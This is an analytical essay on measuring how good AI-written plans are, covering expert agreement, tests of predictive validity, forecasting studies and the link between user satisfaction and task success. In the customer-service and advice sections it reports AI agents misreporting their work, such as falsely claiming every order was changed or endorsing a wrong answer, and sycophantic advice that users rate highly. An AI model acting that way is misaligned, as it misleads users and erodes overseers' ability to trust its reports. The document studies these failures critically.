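In *Can Generative AI Agents Match the Experts?*, Xia, Tam and colleagues tested whether language models could evaluate radiotherapy plans for lung cancer. They used 35 pairs of plans and treated the majority vote of three human experts as the truth. They then scored both the AI systems and the same three experts against that vote.

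| Evaluator | Accuracy | Kappa |
|---|---|---|
| Expert 1 | 0.88 | 0.60 |
| Experts 2 and 3 | 0.94 | 0.77 |
| Group of AI agents | 0.94 | 0.77 |
| GPT-4o alone | 0.88 | 0.53 |

(The text of the abstract swaps Expert 1's accuracy with another score. The figure here comes from its table.)

Each expert was scored against a panel verdict that he or she had helped to decide. If three experts settled yes/no questions by tossing coins, each would match the majority 75% of the time, while an outsider tossing a coin would match it 50% of the time. This inflates the experts' scores but not the AI's, so the AI predicted the panel's verdicts better than its match with the scores of Experts 2 and 3 suggests. The AI's result still doesn't show that the verdicts were right, because the study didn't compare them with what happened to patients.

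The accuracies also don't directly show how often the experts disagreed. If every verdict was yes or no, the panel was split about 24% of the time, because only one of the three experts could be outvoted at a time and their error rates of 12%, 6% and 6% therefore add up.

The reported figures imply that one verdict was given roughly 85% of the time, so kappa is useful here. A program that always gave that verdict would have an accuracy of about 0.85 but a kappa of 0, which makes GPT-4o's accuracy of 0.88 less impressive than it seems.

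A fairer comparison would score each expert against a panel of the other experts, and score the AI against the same panels. With only three experts, the remaining two will sometimes tie, so the evaluator would need at least four.

### Separating errors from differences in goals

Two competent experts can disagree about a plan without either making a mistake. Ozturk Birim and colleagues give the example of a request for a "highly effective" plan, which could mean the one with the highest return, the fastest one, or the one that best satisfies an important stakeholder. Experts may also differ in how much risk they accept. Two engineers might agree that a repair has a 90% chance of restoring the service and a 5% chance of losing some orders, but disagree about whether to accept it because they value the orders differently.

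An agreement statistic counts all of this as disagreement, and a majority vote simply overrules the minority. A few extra steps can help an evaluator tell the cases apart:

1. Ask each expert for forecasts as well as a verdict, such as the chance that the plan will restore the service within an hour.
2. Have the experts rate some of the plans again a few weeks later, without showing them their earlier scores.
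3. Bring together experts who still disagree. Have each explain the verdict and point to the evidence for it.
4. Write down one goal and an acceptable level of risk, and ask for a third rating on those terms.

| What happens | Likely cause | What to do |
|---|---|---|
| An expert reverses the first verdict on re-rating | Random error or an unclear question | Clarify the form or average more ratings |
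| An expert changes the verdict after a colleague points out a fact | An oversight | Record the correction and keep the first rating |
| The experts' forecasts differ and neither moves | A dispute about facts | Test the plan, in a simulator if possible |
| The forecasts match but the verdicts differ | Different goals or attitudes to risk | Set the goal in advance or report both verdicts |

Evaluators must choose a formula to measure how consistent an expert is when rating the same plans again. Qin, Nelson and colleagues (2018) report in *Assessing test–retest reliability of patient-reported outcome measures using intraclass correlation coefficients* that the measurement literature has no consensus on which intraclass correlation to use for repeated ratings. Evaluators should therefore name the one they use.

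Discussing ratings can help explain why experts disagree, but it can also create agreement, since a junior doctor may give way to a senior one without being persuaded. Evaluators should therefore calculate agreement from the ratings that experts gave before they talked, and ask for revised ratings in private. Training has a similar effect. The two doctors in the study by Oren and colleagues first scored six practice histories and discussed their differences until they settled on a common standard. This removes a lot of confusion about what the questions mean, but it can also remove a real difference of opinion. If one doctor starts with a stricter view of what patients can safely manage at home, the evaluator should find out why before training both doctors to use the same standard.

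## Testing whether expert ratings predict results

The two experts who reviewed the 100 invented repair plans agreed on 80 of them, but only results can show how often the experts were right. To test whether ratings have predictive validity, an evaluator has to collect them, carry out the plans and compare the ratings with the results.

### How to run the test

1. Record every rating before anyone carries out a plan. Ask for a probability of success as well as a verdict, and write down what will count as success.
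2. Choose the plans to carry out at random, and include some that the experts rated low.
3. Hide the ratings from the people who carry out the plans and from those who assess the results.
4. Compare the ratings with the results, and check whether they beat a simple rule such as accepting every plan.

The third step matters because people treat an approved plan differently. If they know that two experts liked a plan, an engineer may quietly fix a wrong command in it, and an assessor may count a partial recovery as a success. Either would make the experts' ratings seem to predict results better than they do.

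Low-rated plans are often scarce, so the evaluator can run a larger share of them and adjust for the uneven sampling afterwards. In the invented set, the evaluator could run all 30 plans that at least one expert rejected and a random 30 of the 70 that both accepted. If 19 of the 30 accepted plans work, the estimate is that about 44 of all 70 would work.

Nobody should follow a care plan that experts rejected just to see whether the patient gets worse. Evaluators can test the plan in a simulator if one exists. Otherwise, they can study cases in which staff were going to act anyway. A trial in Kenya, covered in a later section, did this and recorded both clinician-rated errors and patient outcomes.

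### Results for the invented plans

Suppose engineers run all 100 plans in the simulator without seeing the experts' verdicts.

| Verdicts | Plans | Succeeded | Failed | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both experts accepted | 70 | 45 | 25 | 64% |
| Split | 20 | 10 | 10 | 50% |
| Both experts rejected | 10 | 5 | 5 | 50% |
| All plans | 100 | 60 | 40 | 60% |

If two experts each read 100 plans and the company uses just the plans that both accept, its success rate rises only from 60% to 64%.

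Sensitivity and specificity separate the review's two kinds of error. Sensitivity is the share of working plans that the experts accept, here 45 of 60, or 75%. Specificity is the share of failing plans that they don't accept, here 15 of 40, or 37.5%. The other 25 failing plans are false acceptances. The index d′, which combines the two rates, is about 0.36, compared with 1.13 for the experts who looked for planted errors in *EduPanel*.

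On average, each expert was right about 60 plans, the same number as someone who accepts every plan without reading it. Both were right about 50 plans, accepting 45 that worked and rejecting 5 that failed. They disagreed on another 20, and exactly one of them was right about each plan, which adds an average of 10 correct verdicts per expert.

Even the small benefit of the review might be due to chance. Plans that both experts accepted succeeded 14 percentage points more often than the rest, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about −7 to +35. An evaluator would need about 185 accepted plans and 185 others to have an 80% chance of detecting a real difference of this size.

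If experts forecast each plan's probability of success, evaluators can check whether they are overconfident. One measure is the Brier score, the average squared difference between the forecast and the result, where success counts as 1, failure counts as 0, and a lower score is better. Forecasting the base rate of 60% for each of the 70 accepted plans gives a score of 0.231. If the experts had forecast 90% for each, they would have scored 0.296, and a company would have done better to use the base rate than their forecasts.

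### Research ideas before and after execution

*The Ideation–Execution Gap* (Si, Hashimoto and Yang, 2025) tested whether expert ratings of research ideas about language models predict results. The ideas and their first ratings came from an earlier study by the same group. According to *How Is Automated Research Evaluated?* (2026), that earlier study involved 104 researchers and compared human and AI proposals, after editing them into a common style so that reviewers could judge them blind. An agent based on Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote the AI ideas.

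For the new study, 43 researchers each carried out one idea. Experts had written 19 of the ideas and the AI had written 24. The researchers chose topics they knew, and Si and colleagues randomly assigned each of them an idea from those topics without revealing who had written it. The researchers could change details of the experiments but not the proposed method. They spent an average of 103 hours each on the work and wrote it up as a short paper. Another 58 experts, who also weren't told who had written the ideas, then reviewed the papers and code. Each project had four or five reviewers.

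The table gives average scores from 1 to 10 for the same ideas before and after execution.

| Score | Human ideas, before | Human ideas, after | AI ideas, before | AI ideas, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 4.91 | 4.90 | 5.78 | 4.73 |
| Excitement | 4.40 | 4.48 | 5.65 | 3.90 |
| Effectiveness | 4.83 | 4.78 | 6.00 | 4.13 |
| Overall | 4.60 | 3.97 | 5.38 | 3.41 |

The AI ideas scored significantly higher than the human ideas before execution, but after it their scores fell significantly more on all four measures. Their overall score dropped by 1.98 points, while the human ideas' dropped by 0.63. The AI ideas ended up below the human ideas on every measure, although with only 43 ideas, none of those final differences was statistically significant. Some became significant when the researchers counted each of the 181 reviews separately, but several reviews of the same project aren't independent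 tests of the idea.

Changes made during the work explain little of the drop. The researchers made about three changes per idea in both groups. For six AI ideas, they used an automatic evaluation instead of the proposed human one, which made the evaluation cheaper but less convincing. Leaving out those six ideas didn't alter the conclusions.

The reviewers' comments suggest a better explanation. Before the ideas were carried out, some reviewers scored them on the assumption that they would work. One wrote that a proposal would make a solid paper if the experiments succeeded, but that this was "pretty hard to predict". Once they had results, nearly all the reviewers took them into account, and reviewers also noticed missing comparisons and high computing costs. Carrying out the ideas also exposed errors. One AI proposal relied on a dataset that didn't exist, according to the researcher who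 tried to use it.

### Did the first scores predict the later ones?

An average can fall even if experts rank the ideas correctly, so Si and colleagues also calculated how closely the scores before execution matched those after it.

| Score | Correlation for AI ideas | Correlation for human ideas |
|---|---|---|
| Novelty | −0.02 | −0.08 |
| Excitement | −0.32 | 0.21 |
| Effectiveness | 0.17 | 0.02 |
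| Overall | −0.09 | 0.16 |

In these figures, an idea's first score barely predicted how well it did later. But the samples are small, so the 95% confidence intervals for the overall-score correlations are wide, running from about −0.48 to 0.32 for the AI ideas and from about −0.32 to 0.57 for the human ideas. A strong correlation among the AI ideas is therefore unlikely, but the study can't show whether the ratings are useless or modestly useful. Even the correlation of −0.32 for excitement is compatible with no relationship.

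The later scores are also an imperfect measure of results because expert reviewers gave them. A reviewer can mark down a sound idea for a badly written paper, or let the results bias a judgment of its novelty. The effectiveness score is closest to correctness, since reviewers based it on whether the method had beaten existing ones, but its correlations, 0.17 and 0.02, are also weak. One person carried out each idea once, so that person's skill and luck also affected the result.

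The fall in the AI ideas' scores relative to the human ideas' scores is much firmer evidence than the weak correlations. Someone who used the first ratings to choose between human and AI ideas would have chosen the AI ideas, and probably gained nothing. It is still unclear whether the ratings could have helped someone choose among the AI ideas.

### Newer models

Si and colleagues tested ideas from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which is now several generations old. In *TasteVal*, Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) tested how well 20 models and 24 human experts designed series of machine-learning experiments, with the same program writing everyone's code. The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, matched the best human attempts with less than half the computing time, on average. Ideas from such a model might hold up better in practice than Claude 3.5 Sonnet's, but that wouldn't show whether experts can identify the good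 ones.

Nobody appears to have repeated the study with newer models and human raters. In *Towards Execution-Grounded Automated AI Research* (2026), a program ran 50 ideas each from Claude 4.5 Opus, Claude 4.5 Sonnet and GPT-5 and scored them by their results. The best ideas beat the original solutions. This method tests the ideas, but not whether anyone's ratings of them predict the results.

*rTaste* (Kanke, 2026) followed a procedure much like the four steps above, but used models as the raters. Six models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, read recent papers and proposed 415 small experiments in batches of five. For each experiment, the model set a threshold for the result and forecast the chance of passing it, then ranked the five in each batch. Separate copies of two of the six models, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol, attempted every experiment, including the ones ranked last,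 without seeing the ranks or forecasts. Three models audited the results.

The forecasts had a Brier score of 0.192, better than the 0.240 from using the base rate. A model's top-ranked experiment was the one the auditors valued most in 38% of batches, compared with 20% for a random pick, but choosing the experiment the model had written first worked about as well. If Kanke had compared the rankings only with chance, they would have looked more useful than they were.

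The study also shows that whether a proposal passes depends on how it defines success. Four of the proposals on one paper tested the same hypothesis, and three reviewing models rated all four results as supporting it. Three of the proposals set the threshold for success at a difference of 5 percentage points and passed, while the fourth set it at 8 and failed. An evaluator who counted only passes would have recorded the fourth proposal's idea as wrong, although it failed only because its threshold was higher.

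Kanke notes that the study has no human baseline. It therefore can't show whether human experts would have ranked the experiments better.

### Correcting for unreliable scores

Random errors weaken the correlation between ratings and results, even if the experts' underlying judgment is good. The standard formula is:

observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of ratings × reliability of results)

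For example, suppose one expert's ratings have a reliability of 0.40, so the average of three experts' ratings has a reliability of 0.67. Results can be unreliable too, because a plan that works in one run may fail in the next. If the results have a reliability of 0.80, the highest correlation an evaluator should expect between the average rating and the results is √(0.67 × 0.80) = 0.73, even if the experts' underlying judgment is perfect.

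The evaluator divides the observed correlation by 0.73 to estimate the true correlation, which is how well the ratings would predict results if neither contained random error. An observed correlation of 0.30 becomes 0.41. A hospital that will rely on the average of three experts needs to know how well that average predicts results with its random error included. It should therefore correct only for random error in the results, by dividing 0.30 by √0.80, which gives 0.34.

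The correlations that Si and colleagues found would still be weak after this correction. If their scores had the reliabilities in this example, the overall correlation for human ideas would rise from 0.16 to only 0.22, and the one for AI ideas would fall from −0.09 to −0.13. The confidence intervals would widen by the same factor, because the correction adds no information about the ideas.

The correction also assumes that the errors in the ratings and the results are unrelated. If the same expert rates a plan and later assesses its result, a liking for clear prose could raise both scores and create a correlation that has nothing to do with correctness. Dividing by 0.73 would then inflate that correlation. With a small sample or a poor estimate of reliability, the corrected figure can exceed 1, so evaluators should always report the uncorrected one beside it.

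### Running only the highest-rated plans

Most organizations carry out the plans that experts approve and drop the rest. Their records then say little about whether the experts were right.

Suppose the company had run only the 70 invented plans that both experts accepted, and 64% of them had worked. It couldn't tell from this result whether the experts had helped, because it wouldn't know how the other 30 plans would have done. If all 30 would have failed, the base rate was 45% and the experts helped a great deal. If all 30 would have worked, the base rate was 75% and the company would have done better by picking plans at random.

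The same problem weakens correlations, an effect called range restriction. When all the plans have similar ratings, differences in rating can explain little of the difference in results. If the correlation across all plans is r, the expected correlation among the selected ones is:

r × u ÷ √(1 − r² + r²u²)

The ratio u is the standard deviation of ratings among the selected plans divided by the standard deviation among all plans. The table shows how a correlation of 0.50 changes if the ratings follow a bell curve and are linearly related to results.

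| Plans carried out | u | Expected correlation |
|---|---|---|
| All | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| Top half | 0.60 | 0.33 |
| Top fifth | 0.47 | 0.26 |
| Top tenth | 0.41 | 0.23 |

An evaluator who knows every plan's rating can reverse the calculation by replacing u with 1/u. This works only if people chose which plans to run by rating alone. If a manager also dropped plans that looked expensive, the answer may be wrong, and running even a few low-rated plans would be more informative.

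Range restriction may have affected the AI ideas that Si and colleagues tested. The 43 researchers received their ideas at random, regardless of the first scores, which avoids the usual problem of testing only highly rated ideas. But the earlier study had already selected the AI ideas from a larger set, so the worst ones may never have reached the reviewers.

It is just as hard to tell whether a preference is right when nobody has tried one of the options. Li and Chen (2026), in *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories*, compared research ideas that people had carried out with untested rewrites. In 10 of 26 pairs, a judge who read only the final text preferred the rewrite. These preferences are worrying if experiments had shaped the original ideas, but some of the rewrites might have been better.

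Adding terrible plans to the test widens the range of ratings and makes experts look more skilled than they would be on ordinary plans. The test set should therefore resemble the plans the experts will review at work.

### Predicting which of two ideas works better

Wen, Si and colleagues (2025), in *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*, asked experts an easier question with a clearer answer, namely which of two research ideas had won on more benchmarks. Each pair came from a published paper that had tested both ideas on the same benchmarks. Twenty-five researchers, five to a topic, made predictions for 45 pairs on five topics, spending about nine minutes on each pair.

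The majority verdict was right for 22 of the 45 pairs (48.9%), about the rate expected from chance. The 95% confidence interval runs from about 35% to 63%, so the experts may have had a little skill. Wen and colleagues also report a "ceiling" of 60.0% from taking the most accurate expert on each topic. But they picked those experts using the same 45 pairs, and luck alone could produce a higher figure. If five people each tossed coins to judge nine pairs, the most accurate of them would get about 69% right on average.

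The experts also agreed only a little more than they would have by chance. Their individual answers matched the majority verdict 75.1% of the time. Because that majority included their own votes, five people answering by coin toss would match their own majority 69% of the time.

A version of GPT-4.1 given extra training on older pairs and connected to a search tool got 29 of the 45 right (64.4%), seven more than the experts, though the sample is small. It also got 63.6% right on 33 comparisons involving unpublished ideas that researchers had carried out, but the interval around that figure includes 50%. Without the extra training, the models of the time did no better than guessing.

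These results may understate what experts can do. Wen and colleagues describe the 45 pairs as challenging, and their own system scored 77% on the full set of 1,585. Ideas that fail badly seldom get into papers, so the pairs probably included few easy choices. An expert who screens a model's raw output would see more hopeless plans. But the researchers also report that mathematical complexity often misled the experts when the more complex idea was the worse one, a weakness that would matter for any plan.

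People did better on a different kind of question in *Scientific reasoning does not reliably translate into scientific forecasting in frontier AI* (2026). Given a packet of evidence, they answered 73.0% of yes/no questions about advances in AI correctly, while the old model GPT-4o got 52.5% right. Many of the advances had already happened, and although participants had to skip any they recognized, half-remembered news may have helped them.

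### Forecasts of behavioural experiments

Economists and psychologists have tested expert forecasts on a larger scale. In *Predicting Experimental Results*, DellaVigna and Pope (2018) asked 208 academics to forecast the results of an experiment in which online workers pressed two keys in turn for ten minutes. The workers had different incentives, such as a bonus or a donation to charity. The experts learned the results for three incentives and forecast the average number of points workers scored under 15 others.

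The design is a good one to copy for testing ratings of plans. The experiment had already finished, but the researchers didn't open the full results until they had collected all the forecasts. About 550 workers took part under each incentive, so the results were precise.

The average forecast had a correlation of 0.77 with the results, but the confidence interval is wide, from about 0.43 to 0.92, because there were only 15 incentives. A typical expert's forecasts were off by 169 points on average. The average forecast of all 208 experts was off by about 94 points and was more accurate than 96% of the individual experts. Averaging the forecasts of five experts reduced the error to 114 points. Averaging five experts' ratings of a plan may therefore be more accurate than relying on one.

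DellaVigna and Pope found that professors with more citations, a higher rank, or publications on the incentive in question did not forecast results more accurately than other professors. But forecasters who were accurate about one incentive tended to be accurate about the others, especially among students and online workers. This supports choosing raters by their record on plans with known results.

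The experts' advantage also depended on the question. They estimated the number of points better than undergraduates, business students or online workers did. But all these groups were about as good as the experts at ranking the incentives, which is the skill someone needs to choose among several plans.

Experts failed at a similar task in a study of gym attendance. *Megastudies improve the impact of applied behavioural science* (Milkman, Gromet and colleagues, 2021) tested 54 programs for getting people to exercise more on 61,293 participants, according to a later review, *Megastudies*. About 45% of the programs significantly increased weekly gym visits, but impartial judges couldn't predict which would work best. The judges included behavioural scientists and practitioners, and their forecasts were "9.1 times too optimistic", according to a quotation in Timmerman Report's *Beware of the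 expert fallacy but don't fall into the cynicism trap* (2022).

The two studies may have reached different results because their tasks differed. DellaVigna and Pope's experts had three results to calibrate their forecasts, and some of the incentives differed greatly. If most of the gym programs had similar effects, ranking them would have been hard for anyone. Experts may likewise be able to tell a good rescue plan from a hopeless one but not pick the best of ten decent ones.

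In *Politicizing mask-wearing*, academics, practitioners and laypeople forecast how well seven messages would encourage Americans to wear masks. The forecasts correlated with the results, and the academics and practitioners were more accurate than the laypeople, but every group overestimated the messages' effects. An evaluator who has earlier results can correct this kind of optimism fairly easily. If plans that experts gave a 90% chance of success succeeded 60% of the time, the evaluator can treat the experts' next 90% forecast as 60%. This adjustment doesn't help if the plans that experts prefer succeed no more often than the others.

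## What user satisfaction says about task success

Few organizations can afford to have experts rate every plan a model writes, but almost any company can ask its users. Asking for a star rating at the end of a chat may bring in thousands of responses a week. However, many users rate a plan before they find out whether it worked.

### What a satisfaction score can contain

Suppose a woman asks a chatbot to plan her move to another city and gives the plan 5 out of 5. Any of these could have raised her score:

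- The chatbot was polite and seemed to understand that moving is stressful.
- It saved her an evening of making lists.
- She expected little, because the last chatbot she tried was useless.
- She trusts it to have checked the parking rules for the van, although she can't see whether it did.
- She has already called the van company it suggested, and the company had a van free.

Her score could therefore reflect tone, saved effort, expectations, trust or success that she can see. Only the phone call is evidence that the plan is correct, and it covers one step. People's preferences can also depend on how a plan looks. In *A Good Plan is Hard to Find* (2025), 126 people answered questions with the help of model-written plans. Brevity was strongly linked to their preferences, but they did about as well with plans they disliked as with plans they preferred.

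Satisfaction scores are better evidence of task success when users can notice a failure before they give the rating. An engineer who runs a wrong command usually sees an error within seconds, but a shopper whose order the agent failed to change finds out only when the parcel arrives. A patient may never find out that a drug was unnecessary, and a rescue team may never learn that another road to the village was an hour faster. When failures take time to show, the evaluator should ask users again later. For example, the woman who is moving could report next month that the plan had her electricity cut off a week early.

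### Satisfying conversations that failed

*GAUGE* (Bodhwani, Tran and Wei, 2026) measured how often people approve of a customer-service conversation in which the agent failed. It used τ²-bench, in which a language-model agent handles requests to an online shop or an airline, another model plays the customer, and a program checks the final database.

Three lay people each read 150 of these conversations and rated them from 1 to 7. They saw only what the customer would have seen, without the agent's database commands or any record of whether the task had succeeded. They were told to rate "the feeling of being served, not the mechanics". A score of 5 or more counted as satisfied.

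| Panel's rating | Failed | Succeeded | Total | Failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Satisfied | 23 | 17 | 40 | 57.5% |
| Not satisfied | 63 | 47 | 110 | 57.3% |
| All conversations | 86 | 64 | 150 | 57.3% |

The 57.5% failure rate among the 40 conversations with satisfied users is almost the same as the 57.3% rate among all the conversations, so 40 chosen at random would have done about as well. The same 57.5% would have made satisfaction a useful sign of success if 90% of all the conversations had failed, and a warning sign of failure if only 20% had.

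In a rerun, a different model played the customer. This time the rater was also a language model, and 69.8% of the conversations it rated as satisfying had failed. Bodhwani and colleagues count this as the same problem because they compare the figure with a fixed limit of 20%. But about 79% of all conversations in the rerun failed, so those rated as satisfying were slightly more likely than average to have succeeded.

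Forty conversations are also very few. The 95% confidence interval around their 57.5% failure rate is about 42% to 72%, using the Wilson method, which works well for small samples. The true failure rate among satisfying conversations could therefore be well below or well above the base rate. The scores for all 150 conversations are firmer evidence. Their correlation with success was −0.15, with an interval from about −0.30 to 0.01, so a strong positive link is very unlikely in this sample.

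The three raters agreed well (Krippendorff's alpha 0.79), so careless rating doesn't explain the result. They also rated respect, clarity, helpfulness and whether they would return, and none of these ratings predicted success either. The five scores mostly rose and fell together, which may be another halo effect.

In one conversation, a customer asked the agent to change every T-shirt in his pending orders to a small purple one. The agent reported that it had made the changes, and the panel rated the conversation 5.5. But one order was unchanged, and the customer would have found out only when the wrong shirt arrived.

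The panel's scores partly reflected the agent's quality. Bodhwani and colleagues ran one agent in 12 versions and deliberately weakened four of them, for example by cutting replies short. The eight stronger versions succeeded about 65% of the time and had an average panel score of about 4.2. The four weakened ones succeeded about 5% of the time and averaged 3.3. But one weakened version, which had to stop after six steps, never completed a task and still averaged 4.64, higher than all but one of the stronger versions. Its conversations ended partway through, while the agent still seemed to be making progress.

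If raters mostly preferred the stronger versions, satisfaction should have risen with success overall, but it didn't. Perhaps this is because an agent sometimes has to refuse a customer to do its job correctly, such as when the customer wants a fee waived against the airline's policy. A reader may find that conversation unpleasant even though the agent was right.

Bodhwani and colleagues also looked at people's ratings of math tutoring by language models. Of 31 conversations that people rated at least 8 out of 10, 12 contained a wrong result. One tutor's own working led to 330, but the tutor told the student that 165 was correct and got 10 out of 10. We would need the share of wrong results among all the tutoring conversations to tell whether high ratings indicated correct results.

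### A judge that saw the agent's commands

Bodhwani and colleagues also had language models rate about 3,700 conversations by 25 agents. When acting as a supervisor, the model saw the customer's goal and the agent's database commands, and was instructed to prioritize company policy and solving the problem. When acting as a shopper, it saw only the visible conversation and rated how the conversation felt.

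| Conversations | Failure rate |
|---|---|
| All | 40.2% |
| Approved by the model as shopper | 32.7% |
| Approved by the model as supervisor | 20.0% |

Bodhwani and colleagues conclude that the evidence a judge sees matters more than its ability. That may be right, but the two roles were also asked different questions. A fairer test would include a judge that sees only the visible conversation and has to say whether the task succeeded. The human panel wasn't asked that either, so its results don't show that people can't tell whether a task succeeded.

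Comparing the supervisor's 20.0% with the panel's 57.5% would also be misleading, because they come from different sets of conversations. The supervisor approved 63 of the panel's 150 conversations, and 30 of those 63 (47.6%) had failed. That is only a little better than the base rate of failure, 57.3%. The supervisor gave the T-shirt conversation 7 out of 7, even though it could see the commands.

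The supervisor was much better at ranking agents. Its ranking of the 25 agents correlated at 0.94 with their success rates. When two agents' success rates differed by at least 10 percentage points, it ranked the worse one higher about 1% of the time. Among the 87 pairs with closer success rates, it did so in 27, or 31%, with a confidence interval from 11.6% to 50%, which is chance level.

Some of those 27 may not be mistakes. Most of the agents' success rates had a standard error of 3 or 4 points, so the agent that did slightly better in the test may not really be better. Averaging four models' scores left the error rate at 31%, because the models tended to misjudge the same pairs. Declining to rank agents with nearly equal scores cut the error rate to 14.8%, but left more than half of the close pairs unranked.

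### How far the customer-service results apply

The panel members were readers rather than customers, and a customer who has paid for a shirt may check the order before rating the agent. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) describes a study closer to actual use, in which real people played the customer in 165 tasks from τ-bench, the predecessor of τ²-bench, and then rated the agent's success and the quality of its service.

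The tasks in *GAUGE* were also synthetic, and the researchers chose the 150 conversations to cover different conditions. A live service would have a different failure rate, and possibly a different link between satisfaction and success.

The definition of success was also strict. According to *Lost in Simulation* (2026), τ-bench requires the final database to match a single expected result exactly, so the T-shirt conversation counted as a failure even though the agent got 12 of 13 commands right. A customer who got most of what he wanted might reasonably be satisfied, even if he knew about the mistake.

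Finally, these agents acted for the customer, whereas many models only write a plan. A user who carries out a written plan sees each step and may notice a failure sooner. But a user who rates the plan before trying it has even less evidence than the customer had. The failure rates in *GAUGE* therefore shouldn't be applied to written plans without a new test.

### Advice that agrees with the user

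People may also like advice because it takes their side. In *What Users Cannot See*, Chi, Ganesan and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5.6 reply to about 3,000 Reddit posts by people who were venting or wanted advice. It replied to each post three times, once without special instructions, once as a close friend and once as a licensed therapist. Two other language models scored the replies for soothing, reframing (offering another way to see the situation) and endorsing (agreeing with the poster's view of what happened and who was to blame).

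The friend and therapist replies were both more soothing than the replies written without special instructions. The friend replies agreed with people more often and reframed less, while the therapist replies did the opposite. Ninety-four lay adults rated a sample of 90 replies for helpfulness from 0 to 4. The averages were 2.87 for the friend replies, 2.78 for the therapist replies and 2.73 for those without special instructions. Nobody could have told from these ratings that the friend replies agreed with people more often.

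The lay raters also had trouble identifying endorsement when asked about it directly. Two clinically trained raters agreed on 30 instances of endorsement in 60 replies, and a majority of the lay raters caught 18 of them (60%). Chi and colleagues conclude that endorsement is especially hard for lay people to see, but the lay raters' false alarms complicate that conclusion.

| Behavior | Caught | False alarms | d′ |
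|---|---|---|---|
| Soothing | 86% | 41% | 1.3 |
| Reframing | 67% | 20% | 1.3 |
| Endorsing | 60% | 14% | 1.3 |

By this measure, the lay majority was about equally good at recognizing all three behaviors. It missed endorsement more often because lay raters were less willing to report it. Clearer examples on the form might help. However, individual lay raters agreed far less about endorsement than about the other two behaviors, with an intraclass correlation of 0.08.

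Even the two clinical raters agreed only moderately on endorsement (kappa 0.40). The language models' scores matched the clinicians' average more closely (0.63 and 0.65), but comparing a model with an average favours the model, as it did with the 16 managers.

The study didn't measure what happened to anyone who received such a reply, and the raters read about other people's problems. Agreeing can also be the right response when someone has been treated badly. But a man who has misunderstood a quarrel with his sister will probably like advice based on the same mistake. Training models on users' approval may increase this risk.

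### Users who can test the work

Programmers can check more of an agent's work than shoppers can, because they can run the code. *How can we assess human-agent interactions?* (Chen, Malhotra and colleagues, 2026) studied OpenHands, an open-source agent that writes and repairs software. Users could give it one to five stars each time it finished a piece of work. They rated about 5% of more than 36,000 sessions, with an average of 4.07 stars.

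The researchers read 20 sessions with low ratings and found problems such as failed tests and missing software. Users became more frustrated as they repeatedly tried to fix them. In this setting, a low rating often reflected a real failure.

A high rating is harder to interpret. Ratings had a correlation of only 0.117 with pushing code, which means sending it to a shared repository. But pushing code is a poor measure of success, because people sometimes push faulty code and some requests don't require pushing any.

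In one experiment, Chen and colleagues randomly assigned conversations to an agent with or without a visible plan. For complex jobs, the planning version wrote a task list, showed it to the user and updated it as it worked. Satisfaction was 3.1% higher with the plan, but the difference was statistically significant only when the researchers combined the real ratings with predicted ratings for unrated sessions.

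Users may have liked seeing the plan, or the plan may have improved the work. The agent without a plan was 12.8% more likely to misunderstand the user. An evaluator could separate the two explanations by having the agent write a plan every time but showing it to only half of the users.

Chen and colleagues also compared ratings with seven benchmarks. GPT-5 beat Claude Sonnet 4 on six of them, but users preferred Claude on four of the seven matching types of task. The gap was widest for writing code from scratch, where GPT-5 scored 19% higher on the benchmark and 17.9% lower with users. Across the seven types, the correlation between the differences in ratings and in benchmark scores was −0.18 in the paper's table (−0.11 in its text). Between Claude Sonnet 4 and its predecessor, the correlation was 0.66.

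With only seven types of task, the 95% intervals run from about −0.8 to 0.7 and from −0.2 to 0.9, so the difference between the two correlations may be due to chance. A mismatch also doesn't show that the users were wrong, because the benchmarks mostly test an agent working alone on a clearly described task, while real users leave things out, change their minds and correct the agent as it works.

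Another problem is that 95% of sessions have no rating. Users who gave ratings tended to send more messages than those who didn't, so their views may not be typical. *Help Without Being Asked* (2026), which describes a support agent for on-call work, reports that people under pressure often overlooked the feedback buttons. Evaluators should not take a missing rating as a sign that the user was happy or unhappy.

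### On-call engineers and suggested fixes

Engineers may find a suggestion useful even if it is wrong. In the 2023 Microsoft study, Ahmed and colleagues asked engineers to rate, from 1 to 5, how useful language models were overall in resolving incidents. They report that more than 70% gave at least a 3. But 3 is the middle of the scale, and only 11 of the 27 scores in their table (41%) were a 4 or 5.

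The best of the four GPT-3 models averaged 3.16 for the correctness of its suggested fixes. When Ahmed and colleagues counted only the highest score that any of these models received for each incident, the average rose to 4.04. The higher average makes the models look more helpful than they would be during an outage, because the engineers already knew the real fix when they chose the best suggestions. An engineer on call would have to find the right one among up to 20 suggestions without knowing the fix.

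Some engineers said that even an incorrect suggestion could point them towards the cause, and newer work supports this. In *Supporting Industrial Test-Failure Analysis with LLM-Based Systems* (2026), staff at Westermo used reports from language models to investigate failed software tests. They valued the reports mainly for helping them find relevant evidence in the logs, even when they rejected the proposed cause. *ARGUS* (2026) reports interviews with six engineers from one on-call team about a similar tool. The engineers criticized some of its recommended fixes and check each command before running it.

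*Diviner* (2026) reports both results and judgments of quality for a tool that investigates incidents in large computer systems. The tool found the exact cause in 45% of the scored cases and a useful direction in 60%. The time from detecting a problem to mitigating it was about 52% lower (95% confidence interval 45.7% to 57.9%), but this was an observed difference, so other changes may explain part of it. The tool also started investigating roughly half an hour before the usual alerts would have called in staff, and that head start may have helped as much as its advice.

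### What only users can judge

Bodhwani and colleagues accept that satisfaction is a valid measure of experience. A customer who spends an hour arguing with an agent has had bad service even if the refund arrives the next day. Experience also matters for plans, because people may give up on a plan they find confusing or unpleasant.

Users are also the best judges of whether a plan fits their aims, and one study shows how much other measures can miss. Balepur, Hamada and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models Don't Know What You Want*, tested a research assistant that builds a profile of a user from papers the user chooses. When the user asks a question, the assistant proposes actions, such as adding a section on a topic, and writes a report based on the ones the user approves. It did well on automatic measures, so the researchers asked 21 computer scientists to try it with their own papers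 and questions.

These users were satisfied with 73% of the profile entries, proposed actions and parts of reports that they judged. Their complaints included nine common problems that the automatic measures had missed. They most often objected to a proposed action because it would narrow the report too much, and next most often because it strayed from the question. An outside expert might have thought the same actions sensible, because whether an action is too narrow depends on what the user wants to learn.

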